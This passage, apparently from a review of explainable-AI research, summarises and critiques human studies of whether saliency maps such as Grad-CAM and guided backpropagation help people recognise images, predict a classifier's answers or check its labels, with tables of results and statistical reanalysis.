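Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021) ran a larger experiment with a classifier that could do its task. *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* describes how they adapted Peekaboom, an online game in which one player uncovers parts of a picture and another guesses what it shows. In their version, a saliency map determines which parts to uncover. A worker first sees the top-ranked 5% of the pixels and either chooses from several labels or says "I don't know". After a wrong answer or an "I don't know", more of the picture appears, until the worker answers correctly or has seen the whole picture.

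The pictures were 300 photographs of food in 30 classes and 950 of animals in 95 classes. Lu and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and a random order of pixels for a ResNet50. About 3,200 workers took part, each judging 20 pictures for 50 cents or 40 yen, and ten workers judged every combination of picture and method. Guessing carried no penalty, since a wrong answer ruled out an option and uncovered more pixels. This probably raised the scores of all the methods, including the random order.

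The table gives the area under the curve that plots accuracy against the share of pixels shown or removed. In the rows marked "top pixels shown", the classifier was given the kind of image that people saw. In the rows marked "top pixels removed", it was given the rest of the photograph.

| Viewer and images | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | SmoothGrad | Plain gradient | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
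| Food: people, top pixels shown | **0.639** | 0.469 | 0.425 | 0.396 | 0.334 |
| Food: classifier, top pixels shown | **0.669** | 0.340 | 0.265 | 0.316 | 0.136 |
| Food: classifier, top pixels removed (lower is better) | 0.159 | **0.060** | 0.072 | 0.087 | 0.140 |
| Animals: people, top pixels shown | **0.752** | 0.696 | 0.592 | 0.608 | 0.354 |
| Animals: classifier, top pixels shown | **0.619** | 0.311 | 0.294 | 0.354 | 0.137 |
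| Animals: classifier, top pixels removed (lower is better) | 0.115 | **0.048** | 0.054 | 0.059 | 0.137 |

When the classifier was given only the top-ranked pixels, its ranking of the methods came close to people's, although Lu and colleagues stress that no automated test reproduced people's ranking exactly. Grad-CAM came first and the random order last for both people and the classifier, on both food and animals. Without the random order, the rank correlation between people and the classifier, calculated from these areas, is 0.8 for both food and animals. When the classifier was instead given the photographs with those pixels removed, the correlation is −0.2 for food and −0.4 for animals. Four methods are too few for a precise correlation, but the contrast is large. Much of the apparent disagreement between people and automated tests comes from showing people the top-ranked pixels but removing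 those pixels for the classifier.

Grad-CAM shows this most clearly. It was the best method on food when the classifier was shown only the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest, but worse than a random order when the classifier was shown only the remaining pixels. The likely cause is distribution shift, which is worse when the removed pixels are scattered than when they form a single blob. Lu and colleagues compare removing many scattered pixels to adding white noise, which can fool a classifier.

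People and the classifier still disagree somewhat when both see the top pixels. On animals, people did much better with guided backpropagation than with the plain gradient (0.696 against 0.608), but the classifier did slightly worse (0.311 against 0.354). People also did nearly as well with guided backpropagation as with Grad-CAM, whereas the classifier scored only half as high. This is probably because people can recognise an animal from a sketch of its outline and the classifier can't. On food, people, like the classifier, did much worse with guided backpropagation than with Grad-CAM, perhaps because it is hard to tell soup from curry by its outline.

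Lu and colleagues also tested how many workers they needed. On food, the methods ranked in the same order with a random sample of the answers, with fewer than one worker for every three combinations of picture and method, as with all ten workers. On animals, only SmoothGrad and the plain gradient changed places, and their scores were almost equal. A study that compares average performance can therefore do better by showing each of many pictures to a few people than by showing ten faces to 62 people.

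### Regions chosen by people and by algorithms

Both experiments used only attribution methods to select the pixels. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2024) also used regions that people had chosen. Its 60 photographs showed objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). In an earlier study, a camera had tracked the eyes of 25 people as they classified the photographs, and they had also outlined the area they considered most relevant. Their eye movements and outlines provided two sets of regions. The other two came from Grad-CAM and from XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients scores over coherent segments of the image. Every masked image showed exactly 5% of the photograph, and the rest was black.

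In the main experiments, participants saw a label such as "windmill" for one second, then a region, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. In the first experiment, with 24 people, wrong labels came from all the other classes, so participants could often reject "desert" just because the region looked like part of a room. In the second, with 24 new people, a wrong label was always the other class of the same type, such as "lighthouse" for a windmill. The table compares participants' errors in the second experiment with how often a ResNet-152, given the same regions, placed the true class among its five most likely answers out of 365.

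| Region chosen by | Objects: people's errors | Objects: network correct | Indoor: people's errors | Indoor: network correct | Landscapes: people's errors | Landscapes: network correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's gaze | 4.0% | 35% | 6.2% | 0% | 12.9% | 5% |
| People's drawings | 4.2% | 80% | 9.0% | 0% | 10.4% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 30% | 6.0% | 0% | 15.0% | 15% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 50% | 16.2% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

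For people, the better attribution method depended on the type of image. Grad-CAM often revealed the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and left out the top, which distinguishes them. In dining rooms, it tended to reveal the dishes on the table, which identify the room. XRAI tended to reveal single surfaces with clear edges, such as the seat of a chair or a computer monitor, and a monitor without its surroundings looks like a dark square. Later, 32 of the participants rated how well each region showed its class, and their ratings followed much the same pattern as the errors.

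Müller and colleagues conclude that people and the network largely agreed about the two attribution methods, since both did better with XRAI on objects and with Grad-CAM on landscapes. The evidence for this is thin. With only 20 photographs of each type, the network classified ten object images correctly with XRAI and six with Grad-CAM, and three landscapes with Grad-CAM and none with XRAI. People's errors on landscapes differed significantly between the two methods in the first experiment but not in the second. No comparison is possible for indoor scenes because the network failed with every region.

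People and the network differed more on the regions that people chose. People did about equally well with gaze regions and drawn regions, but on objects the network got 16 of 20 right with drawn regions and only 7 with gaze regions. The two kinds of region covered similar parts of the photographs. Müller and colleagues suspect that the gaze regions lowered the network's accuracy because they consisted of separate blobs with sharp edges, which people could ignore. They haven't tested this, but it fits the evidence that a mask's shape can affect a classifier as much as the content it reveals.

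The tasks behind the two columns also differed. People decided whether one given label fitted, and in the second experiment only two labels were possible for each type of image. The network had to choose from 365 classes, including many other kinds of room. A closer comparison would check only whether the network scored "office" higher than "dining room". The network might do much better than 0% on that test.

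For indoor scenes, the network did best with XRAI's regions once about 25% of the image was visible, and beyond 30% its top five predictions included the true class for about 90% of the photographs. Yet at 5%, people had done worst with XRAI's indoor regions. Nobody tested people with larger regions, so it's unclear whether their ranking would also have changed. For objects, showing more of the drawn regions or of XRAI's regions made the network less accurate, apparently because the surroundings interfered with recognizing the lighthouse.

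On objects, the network was more accurate with the regions people had drawn than with those from either explanation method. These people knew nothing about how the network worked. They drew around the object, such as a lighthouse, which is what a network needs to classify the image correctly. When this task is used to measure faithfulness, the network's accuracy on a region therefore measures how well the region shows the true class, whether or not the region reflects what the network relied on when it classified the whole photograph.

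### Fragments that only a network can read

People and classifiers can also part because a classifier can use evidence that people can't see. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for the smallest set of pixels $S$ that keeps a network confident:

$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

Here $x_S$ is the image with every pixel outside $S$ replaced by the average colour, $f_c$ is the probability the network assigns to its original answer $c$, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.99. The search repeatedly hides the pixel whose loss reduces the network's confidence least, so the pixels that remain longest matter most in combination.

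On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues kept the last 5% of pixels (about 51 out of 1,024). Three networks classified these fragments almost as accurately as the whole images (92.5% against 92.5%, 94.8% against 95.2%, and 93.3% against 93.7%) and were slightly more confident on the fragments. With a random 5% of the pixels, their accuracy fell to chance, 10%. Four people classifying fragments from 100 of the images were right 19.2% of the time, perhaps from clues such as blue for sky.

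Larger photographs gave similar results. A network trained on ImageNet needed on average only 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and those pixels were often outside the object. For "pizza" they were mainly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for "traffic light" they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues conclude that if a network relies only on such patterns, a faithful map should look nonsensical, and a method that produces sensible maps would mislead its users. People shown the masked images would give the faithful map a very low score.

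It's less certain that the networks rely on these fragments when they see whole images. One network classified its fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained on the same data, got only 25.8% of them right. This suggests that the search partly found quirks of one network's response to blacked-out images. Carter and colleagues reply that the fragments contain real evidence, because new networks that they trained only on fragments reached 92% to 95% accuracy on new fragments. But the choice of which pixels to keep can itself reveal the class, as Rong and colleagues found when they trained a network on masks alone. The experiment does show that 5% of the pixels can be enough for a network to classify an image, even when people can learn almost nothing from them.

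The size of the gap also depends on training. Networks needed larger fragments when Carter and colleagues trained them with randomly missing pixels or averaged the answers of several networks. Human accuracy rose steadily with fragment size, so people would probably find these networks' fragments easier to recognise.

### Outlines that people can complete

The opposite also happens. People can recognise a pan from a few disconnected pieces of its outline, because human vision joins pieces that line up. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested this ability in 50 people and more than 1,000 networks. They erased parts of the outlines of everyday objects, showed each picture for a fifth of a second, and asked people to choose from 12 categories. With 35% of the pieces left, people were right about half the time, compared with 8% by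 guessing.

Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted curves of accuracy against the logarithm of the number of pieces. In these fits, doubling the number of pieces adds about 20 percentage points to people's accuracy but only about three to that of ready-made networks. Fitting a new final layer to each network with 120 fragmented pictures raises the networks' gain to about six points. A method that picks out edges, such as guided backpropagation, therefore gives people information that they can use far better than most classifiers can.

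This difference between people and models is shrinking. Lonnqvist and colleagues found that networks trained on billions of images came closer to people, and that GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, nearly matched them without special training. *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026) reports that masked autoencoders, networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of images, tend to continue a line across a gap when the visible pieces line up. Some models now fill in too much. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), Guo, Qian and colleagues removed an expected part from familiar objects and found that ten models that answer questions about images often reported the part as present. Comparing people with one classifier from 2019 therefore can't establish how people differ from classifiers in general.

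The choice of images can also create an apparent difference between people and machines, because whichever is at the limit of what it can recognise will look more sensitive. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses experiments that crop a photograph until people can only just recognise it. Cropping slightly further lowered people's accuracy by 71 percentage points and machines' by only 14, which seemed to show that people depend on precise details that machines ignore. But when other researchers used an automatic search to choose the critical crops for a network, the network's accuracy fell more sharply and people's fell only a little. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum, 2020) also reports sharp drops for networks on crops chosen to suit networks. A fair experiment therefore needs images near the limit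 of both people and machines.

### What recognition measures

*More Than Words* (2021), a paper on text classifiers, distinguishes between using the features an explanation selects to work out the true label and using them to predict the model's answer. All three experiments with masked images asked people for the true label, so they measured how well a map's top-ranked pixels show the true class to a person who can see little or nothing else.

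A map can do well on this measure without being faithful, as the regions people drew around lighthouses show. A faithful map could also do badly if the classifier relies on scattered pixels or on the sky. The measure is also weak evidence of usefulness. Müller and colleagues accept this, and present their experiments as basic research into what the regions contain. Researchers can still use the task to learn whether people can identify what a map has marked; a monitor cut out of an office, for example, looks like a dark square.

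When the classifier does the task, the result measures whether the top-ranked pixels are sufficient for an answer, given a particular fill. This bears on faithfulness only if the researcher scores the classifier against its own original answer. Scoring people against the classifier's original answer would make theirs a completely different task. If the classifier mistakes an angry face for a happy one and the map reveals why, a person who understands the map should answer "happy", which is scored as a mistake in the recognition task.

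## When people must predict the classifier's answers

In forward simulation, the right response to that misread face would be "happy", so recognising what is in the picture is not enough. When the classifier makes a mistake, people can only guess its answer unless they have learned something about how it works.

### Noticing features without predicting answers

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would find a cat or a horse in each of 14 test photographs. With each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples from the network's training set: six in which it had found the animal, three in which it had missed it, and three in which it had reported an animal that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw a layer-wise relevance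 propagation map for every example, but nobody saw a map of a test photograph. Participants earned £8, plus 50 pence for each correct prediction.

People with maps predicted the classifier's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one photograph in 14. Half of the people in each group also saw bar charts of the network's scores, which made no significant difference. People were about equally confident with and without maps.

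Even 60.7% is a poor result, because the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so someone who always answered "yes" would have been right 71% of the time. Participants also overestimated the network's accuracy. Their answers implied that it was right in 67% of cases, but it was right on only six of the 14 photographs. Across all participants, predictions were correct 79.4% of the time when the network had correctly found the animal, 46.9% when it had reported one that wasn't there, and 36.7% when it had missed one.

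The paper's conclusion gives slightly higher figures for the network's mistakes, 49.2% and 43.8%, apparently for the people with maps. If so, people without maps were right on about 45% of the false alarms and 30% of the missed animals, and the maps helped mostly with the missed animals. But only four photographs were of missed animals, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support conclusions about separate types of outcome.

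The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to. The researchers sorted these into features that a map could highlight, such as ears and legs, and general attributes, such as background, colour and blur. Features that a map could highlight made up 83.9% of those named by people with maps and 54.6% of those named by people without them. Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that the maps helped people learn what the network was sensitive to. The maps did change people's beliefs about the network, but nobody checked whether it relied on the ears and legs that people named, so the result doesn't show that the new beliefs were more accurate.

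Correct beliefs about features might not have helped much either. Someone who knows that the network uses a horse's legs still has to find the legs in a new photograph, where they may be bent or half hidden, and guess how much the score would fall without them. Other influences, such as contrast and lighting, are properties of the whole picture, so no map can mark them as a region. Maps of animals the network missed are especially unhelpful because they usually highlight very little. The network may have missed the animal because some feature was absent, and a map can't highlight a feature that isn't in the picture.

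### Learning with maps, predicting without them

The experiment with cats and horses tested one attribution method on one network. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared six methods in three situations. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each $1.40 for five to eight minutes.

The experiment had three rounds. In each, participants studied five images along with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most groups saw a map with each of the five training images, but no group saw maps with the new ones. This rules out tricks like Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted punctuation, because people had to learn a rule that carried over to new images to benefit from the maps. The training images stayed available during the test, so people didn't have to memorise them.

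Each person took part in one of eight conditions, with about 30 people per condition in each situation. Six conditions used maps from an attribution method and one used no maps. The eighth used a placebo map, which marked whatever stands out in the photograph regardless of the classifier.

The analyses cover only 723 of the 1,150 participants, because Colin and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a practice session with maps, a quiz about the instructions, or a question whose answer was still on the screen. The results therefore describe people who had shown they could follow the task, and less careful users would probably benefit less from the maps.

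### The Utility score

Colin and colleagues measure the benefit of maps as a ratio:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer for a new image $x$, and $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ examples with maps. The denominator is the accuracy of people who studied the same examples without maps. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference.

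In the first situation, people who trained with Grad-CAM maps were right 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time in the three rounds, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for people without maps. Dividing the first group's accuracy by the second's gives ratios of 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34. Colin and colleagues define the overall Utility score as the area under the curve through these ratios, and the published score of 1.34 matches their simple average.

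The ratio is hard to compare across situations because the highest possible score depends on how well people do without maps. If they are already right 75% of the time, perfect predictions would score only 1.33. SmoothGrad removed a larger share of people's errors in the second situation (about 40%) than in the first (about 32%), but its Utility was lower in the second (1.13) than in the first (1.20).

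### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The first situation used a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the background, a problem Ribeiro and colleagues had made famous. Half of the answers participants saw were wrong, so anyone who just named the animal would match the classifier only half the time.

In the second, the classifier sorted leaves into two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae, which people can't tell apart by overall shape. The classifier seems to have used the veins or the edges. The third used a ResNet50 that often confuses kit foxes and red foxes. Again, half of its answers were wrong.

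The table gives the Utility scores, with bold marking those significantly better than no map. Gradient × Input multiplies the plain gradient by the pixel's value.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
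| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

With Grad-CAM, people's average accuracy on huskies and wolves rose from 61.6% to 82.5%. This is strong evidence that a saliency map can help people learn something about a classifier. The control map didn't help, so the improvement didn't come just from paying more attention.

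The plain gradient shared last place among the six methods on huskies and wolves but did as well as any on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that different methods suit evidence of different sizes. On a large patch of snow, the gradient's map breaks up into speckle that hides the simple rule, whereas Grad-CAM covers the patch with one blob. On leaves, the blob is too coarse to show whether the veins or the edge mattered. This explanation is plausible, but the leaf results support it only weakly. Grad-CAM's score of 1.10 was not significantly better than no map, while Integrated Gradients' nearly identical 1.11 was.

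The leaf experiment may also have measured how well people learned to tell the two plant families apart, as well as how well they understood the classifier. People without maps already predicted 75% of its answers. Colin and colleagues did not control for prior knowledge there because they didn't expect the participants to know botany. But if the classifier was usually right, a map could help people predict its answers simply by showing them how the families differ. That would be more useful to a botanist than to someone looking for faults in the classifier.

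No method helped on foxes. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, since even the 9.5-point gain in average accuracy from Integrated Gradients on huskies and wolves was not significant. But there is little sign of a missed benefit, because five of the six methods scored below 1 and the sixth scored exactly 1. A more important limitation is that Colin and colleagues describe the fox experiment as a test of whether maps help people understand failures on ImageNet, but it used only one pair of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen because the classifier often confused them.

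Colin and colleagues also say that the control map made people worse at predicting the classifier, and conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats this in its account of the experiment. The evidence is thin, because the control score was slightly below 1 in two situations and slightly above it in the third, and Colin and colleagues report no significant difference between the control map and no map.

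Biessmann and Refiano had measured speed as well as accuracy, but speed did not reliably show which maps were useful. People who trained with Grad-CAM were the quickest on both huskies and leaves, yet Grad-CAM was the most useful method only on huskies.

### Faithfulness, simplicity, and "where" versus "what"

Colin and colleagues first considered whether the maps failed on foxes because they were less faithful. They measured faithfulness only by deletion in the main text, then repeated the analysis in an appendix with insertion and with μFidelity, which checks whether hiding random sets of pixels changes the output by as much as their scores imply. None of the three measures predicted Utility. If anything, the relation with deletion was slightly negative, and some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful.

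They call this alarming and suggest that concentrating on faithfulness may come at the expense of usefulness. That conclusion is too strong, because a correlation across only six methods in each situation can show very little. All three measures are also masking tests and share the weaknesses of such tests, so a poor correlation with Utility could mean that faithfulness doesn't help people or that the tests don't measure it well. Comparing faithfulness between situations is harder still, because each used a different classifier and deletion scores depend heavily on the classifier. A more direct approach is to deliberately vary how correct the explanations are, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) does with time series.

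The second possible explanation was that some maps are too complicated to understand. Colin and colleagues measured complexity by how well a map compresses as a JPEG file, since a simple blob takes up less space than scattered dots. On huskies and wolves, simpler maps were more useful, but that classifier used a broad area of background, which suits simple maps. On leaves, where the evidence was finer, complexity had no clear relation to usefulness. The fox maps weren't unusually complex.

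They favour the explanation that a saliency map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Location is nearly enough for the wolf classifier, because people who see that the map marks the background can easily notice the snow. A map that marks a fox's ears doesn't show whether the classifier used their shape, size or colour. Since both kinds of fox have ears, knowing where to look isn't enough to predict the answer.

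If the image patches that matter to the classifier look alike in both classes, knowing "where" they are should be of little use. To test this, Colin and colleagues cut out the patches that each method ranked highest and compared them between the two classes, using a measure that approximates human judgements of similarity. The similarity scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves, from 0.28 to 0.44 for leaves and from 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. They report that higher similarity correlated strongly with lower Utility, and suggest that maps may stop being useful above some threshold.

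Their published scores allow a closer look. The correlation between similarity and Utility, calculated from the tables, is about −0.75 over all 18 combinations of method and situation. Within the situations it varies a great deal:

| Situation | Correlation between similarity and Utility |
|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | −0.97 |
| Leaves | −0.62 |
| Leaves without Gradient × Input | 0.01 |
| Foxes | −0.31 |

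The relation on leaves depends entirely on one method. Much of the overall correlation comes from differences between the three situations, which also differ in many other ways. The idea of a threshold also conflicts with the results for Integrated Gradients on leaves. Its similarity score was 0.411, slightly higher than that of any method on foxes, yet it helped people significantly.

The distinction between "where" and "what" still convincingly describes what a map leaves out, and it fits people's difficulty in predicting whether a network would find a horse. But the failure on foxes could also have another cause, because the classifier's confusions may follow no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples, even with a perfect description of the features. To separate these explanations, experimenters would have to tell people what the classifier used in the marked regions and see whether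 their predictions improved.

### Ratings and performance in the same study

Kares and colleagues gave people a task closer to inspecting a classifier before using it. Their 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, each saw maps from only one method: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of that class a ResNet50 would classify correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs the classifier would label correctly. At the end, they rated their trust in the maps and the classifier and their satisfaction with the explanations. The values in the table come from the published regression results.

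| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the maps, out of 5 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for individual photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

None of the ratings differed significantly between the methods, so ratings alone would have given no reason to choose one over another. The estimates of accuracy did differ significantly, with people who had Grad-CAM coming closer to the truth than either of the other groups. On individual photographs, Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME but not than guided backpropagation.

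The differences in performance are small, though, and the study had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the methods helped. An error rate of 37% is better than tossing a coin, but participants might have done better by always predicting that the classifier would be right. The ResNet50 tested by Hooker and colleagues classified about 77% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, so if the six photographs in each class were typical, that strategy would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time.

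The way the maps were drawn could also explain Grad-CAM's advantage. Kares and colleagues laid Grad-CAM's heat map over a clearly visible photograph and LIME's map over a faint one, but showed guided backpropagation's map without a photograph behind it. People usually display the methods in these ways. Every group also saw the original photographs above the maps, but participants with guided backpropagation had to match the two pictures by eye. Zhao and colleagues had already found that drawing the same map differently changes people's judgements. The study by Kares and colleagues therefore supports Grad-CAM as people normally see it, but not necessarily the calculation behind it.

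### Seven measures and one reversed sign

Kares and colleagues also computed seven measures for the same maps. Besides insertion and deletion, they used monotonicity, which measures how well a map's values track the classifier's confidence as pixels are added. Average sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. The energy pointing game, a localisation score, is the share of a map's total importance that falls inside a box people drew around the object. Sparseness and entropy measure how concentrated the importance is.

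They treat a low value of sparseness as better, describing the measure as a count of non-zero values. But they computed it with Quantus, a software library that defines sparseness as the Gini index of the map's absolute values and lists higher scores as better. Economists use the same index to measure inequality of income. DEEL, a research project with its own software for evaluating explanations, gives the formula:

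$$\text{Gini}(x) = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,x_{(i)}}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{(i)}} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest of the $n$ values. For a map with four pixels, the formula gives 0 if all four have the same importance, and $2 - 1.25 = 0.75$, the maximum, if one pixel has all the importance. With thousands of pixels, the maximum is close to 1. A higher value therefore means a sparser map, and Kares and colleagues interpreted the measure the wrong way round.

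Their own results support this correction. Entropy is low when importance is concentrated, and by this measure guided backpropagation's maps are the most concentrated, followed by LIME's and then Grad-CAM's. Sparseness gives the same order if higher values mean sparser maps, and the reverse order if lower values do. The table below uses the corrected direction, with the best value for each measure in bold.

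| Measure | Better if | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | higher | **0.901** | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion | lower | 0.127 | **0.069** | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | higher | 0.734 | **0.830** | 0.486 |
| Sparseness | higher | 0.428 | **0.808** | 0.556 |
| Entropy | lower | 10.49 | **9.30** | 10.11 |
| Average sensitivity | lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | **0.901** |
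| Energy pointing game | higher | 0.39 | **0.44** | 0.41 |

Guided backpropagation is now best on five of the seven measures instead of four, while Grad-CAM remains best only on insertion. The contrast with people's performance is therefore slightly stronger than Kares and colleagues reported.

Guided backpropagation's five wins don't make it the more faithful method. Only two of them, deletion and monotonicity, concern faithfulness, and it came last on insertion, the third faithfulness measure. Kares and colleagues still suggest that it may be the better choice for regulatory audits and safety-critical uses, though they call the evidence inconclusive. This is poor advice, because an auditor needs to know what the trained network does, and guided backpropagation fails the sanity checks.

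### Which associations survive

Kares and colleagues also tested whether better scores go with better estimates within each method. For each method and measure, they fitted a model that predicts the error in people's estimates of accuracy from the average score of the three maps shown. A positive coefficient means higher scores went with larger errors. If a measure reflects what helps people, the coefficient should be negative when higher scores are better and positive when lower scores are better.

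The table gives the published coefficients, with the expected sign for sparseness corrected. Asterisks mark results that were significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | Expected sign | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | − | −6.85 | 0.54 | 9.54* |
| Deletion | + | 2.36 | 43.43* | 24.32* |
| Monotonicity | − | −5.53 | 32.37* | −0.86 |
| Sparseness | − | 13.97 | −46.33* | −13.33* |
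| Entropy | + | −15.26* | 9.03* | −1.38 |
| Average sensitivity | + | −305.60* | −1.63 | −95.04* |
| Energy pointing game | − | −13.80* | −17.78* | −5.38 |

A coefficient's size depends on the scale of its measure, so −305.60 does not necessarily indicate a huge effect. For deletion with guided backpropagation, a score worse by 0.1 was associated with an error about 4.3 percentage points larger.

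Kares and colleagues conclude that most of the measures are inversely related to people's understanding. As they read the signs, five of the 12 significant results go in the expected direction and seven go against it. But two of those seven are sparseness results that should be expected if concentrated maps are easier to use. Correcting how these two are read leaves seven results in the expected direction and five against it.

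The written results also mistakenly list entropy with guided backpropagation as both an expected and an unexpected result. The coefficients show that the entropy result was expected with guided backpropagation and unexpected with Grad-CAM. The corrected pattern is fairly coherent. With guided backpropagation, people did better when the maps were more concentrated, by either measure. With Grad-CAM, they did better when the maps were more spread out, though only entropy was significant. The Grad-CAM blob may sometimes have been too small to show the relevant part of the object, but the study didn't test this.

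Four metrics still give counterintuitive results: insertion with LIME, monotonicity with guided backpropagation, entropy with Grad-CAM, and average sensitivity with both Grad-CAM and LIME. The results for deletion and the energy pointing game don't depend on the correction. Both have the expected sign with all three methods, and each is significant with two.

All these associations are weaker evidence than the asterisks suggest, because each rests on only 12 classes. Everyone in a group saw the same maps, so a measure took just 12 values for each method, however many people made estimates. The models allowed for differences between participants but not for other differences between classes. If people tend to guess about 70% whatever they see, their errors will be small for classes on which the classifier is about 70% accurate. Any measure that happens to differ for those classes will then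 appear to predict people's understanding. Running 21 separate tests makes such coincidences more likely.

Another problem is that the association found for the energy pointing game may partly reflect the instructions. They told participants that a classifier is probably working well if the map highlights the distinctive features of the animal. Before continuing, participants had to answer correctly that a map highlighting the background suggests a classifier that is not performing well. People who followed this advice would give higher estimates when more of the map fell on the object, and those estimates would be closer to the truth whenever the classifier was accurate. The same advice would mislead anyone inspecting a classifier that gets good results by using the background.

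Kares and colleagues contrast their result with a finding by Colin and colleagues that the energy pointing game doesn't predict people's performance, but Colin and colleagues never tested that measure. Both studies tested deletion, and their results conflict less than they seem to. Colin and colleagues compared attribution methods and found that those with better deletion scores weren't more useful. The association that Kares and colleagues found is across classes, within a single method. When they compared methods, their results agreed with the earlier study's, since guided backpropagation had by far the best deletion score but people made better estimates with Grad-CAM.

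## When people classify images or check the classifier's answers

A radiologist who uses a classifier has to judge whether its answer is right, but doesn't have to predict it, since the answer is already on the screen. A saliency map is useful here if it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or read the image better themselves.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested this with 320 lay people and 11 machine-learning researchers. Participants saw a photograph with a ResNet-34's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Of the lay people, 161 judged ImageNet photographs and 159 judged photographs of dogs from 120 breeds.

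Each lay participant worked in one of five conditions. The no-explanation group saw only the label and the confidence score. Two groups also saw a saliency map, one group from Grad-CAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small regions that best preserve the classifier's confidence. A fourth group saw a heat map from a program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. The fifth saw the "nearest neighbours", the three training photographs of the predicted class that the classifier's internal features placed closest to the test photograph.

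Before every question, all five groups also read a short definition of the label and saw three randomly chosen training photographs of that class. This made the baseline demanding, because even people without an explanation could compare the test photograph with examples.

Each collection had 150 photographs that the classifier got right, 150 that it got wrong and 150 adversarial ones, altered slightly to fool it. Two thirds of the labels were therefore wrong, far more than in ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues also sorted the unaltered photographs by difficulty. Easy ones had a right label with at least 80% confidence or a wrong label with less than 30%. Hard ones had a wrong label with at least 80% confidence or a right label with less than 30%. Medium ones had a confidence of 40 to 60%. A "hard" photograph is therefore one with a misleading confidence score, not necessarily one that is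 hard to recognise.

The experiment used equal numbers of each kind, so Nguyen and colleagues weighted each kind by how often it occurs in the full collection to estimate accuracy on ordinary photographs. The table shows the share of correct decisions. Most of the adversarial figures and some of the weighted ones are approximate because they were calculated from the published averages.

| Shown besides the confidence score | ImageNet, equal numbers | ImageNet, weighted | ImageNet, adversarial | Dogs, equal numbers | Dogs, weighted | Dogs, adversarial |
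|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% | 84.8% | 71% | 58.3% | 76.5% | 68% |
| Grad-CAM | 73.9% | 88.8% | 70% | 58.5% | 79.8% | 65% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.4% | 88.0% | 75% | 55.7% | 76.1% | 59% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.3% | 87.0% | 72% | 58.9% | 75.1% | 67% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.6% | 88.2% | 75% | 56.7% | 82.9% | 58% |

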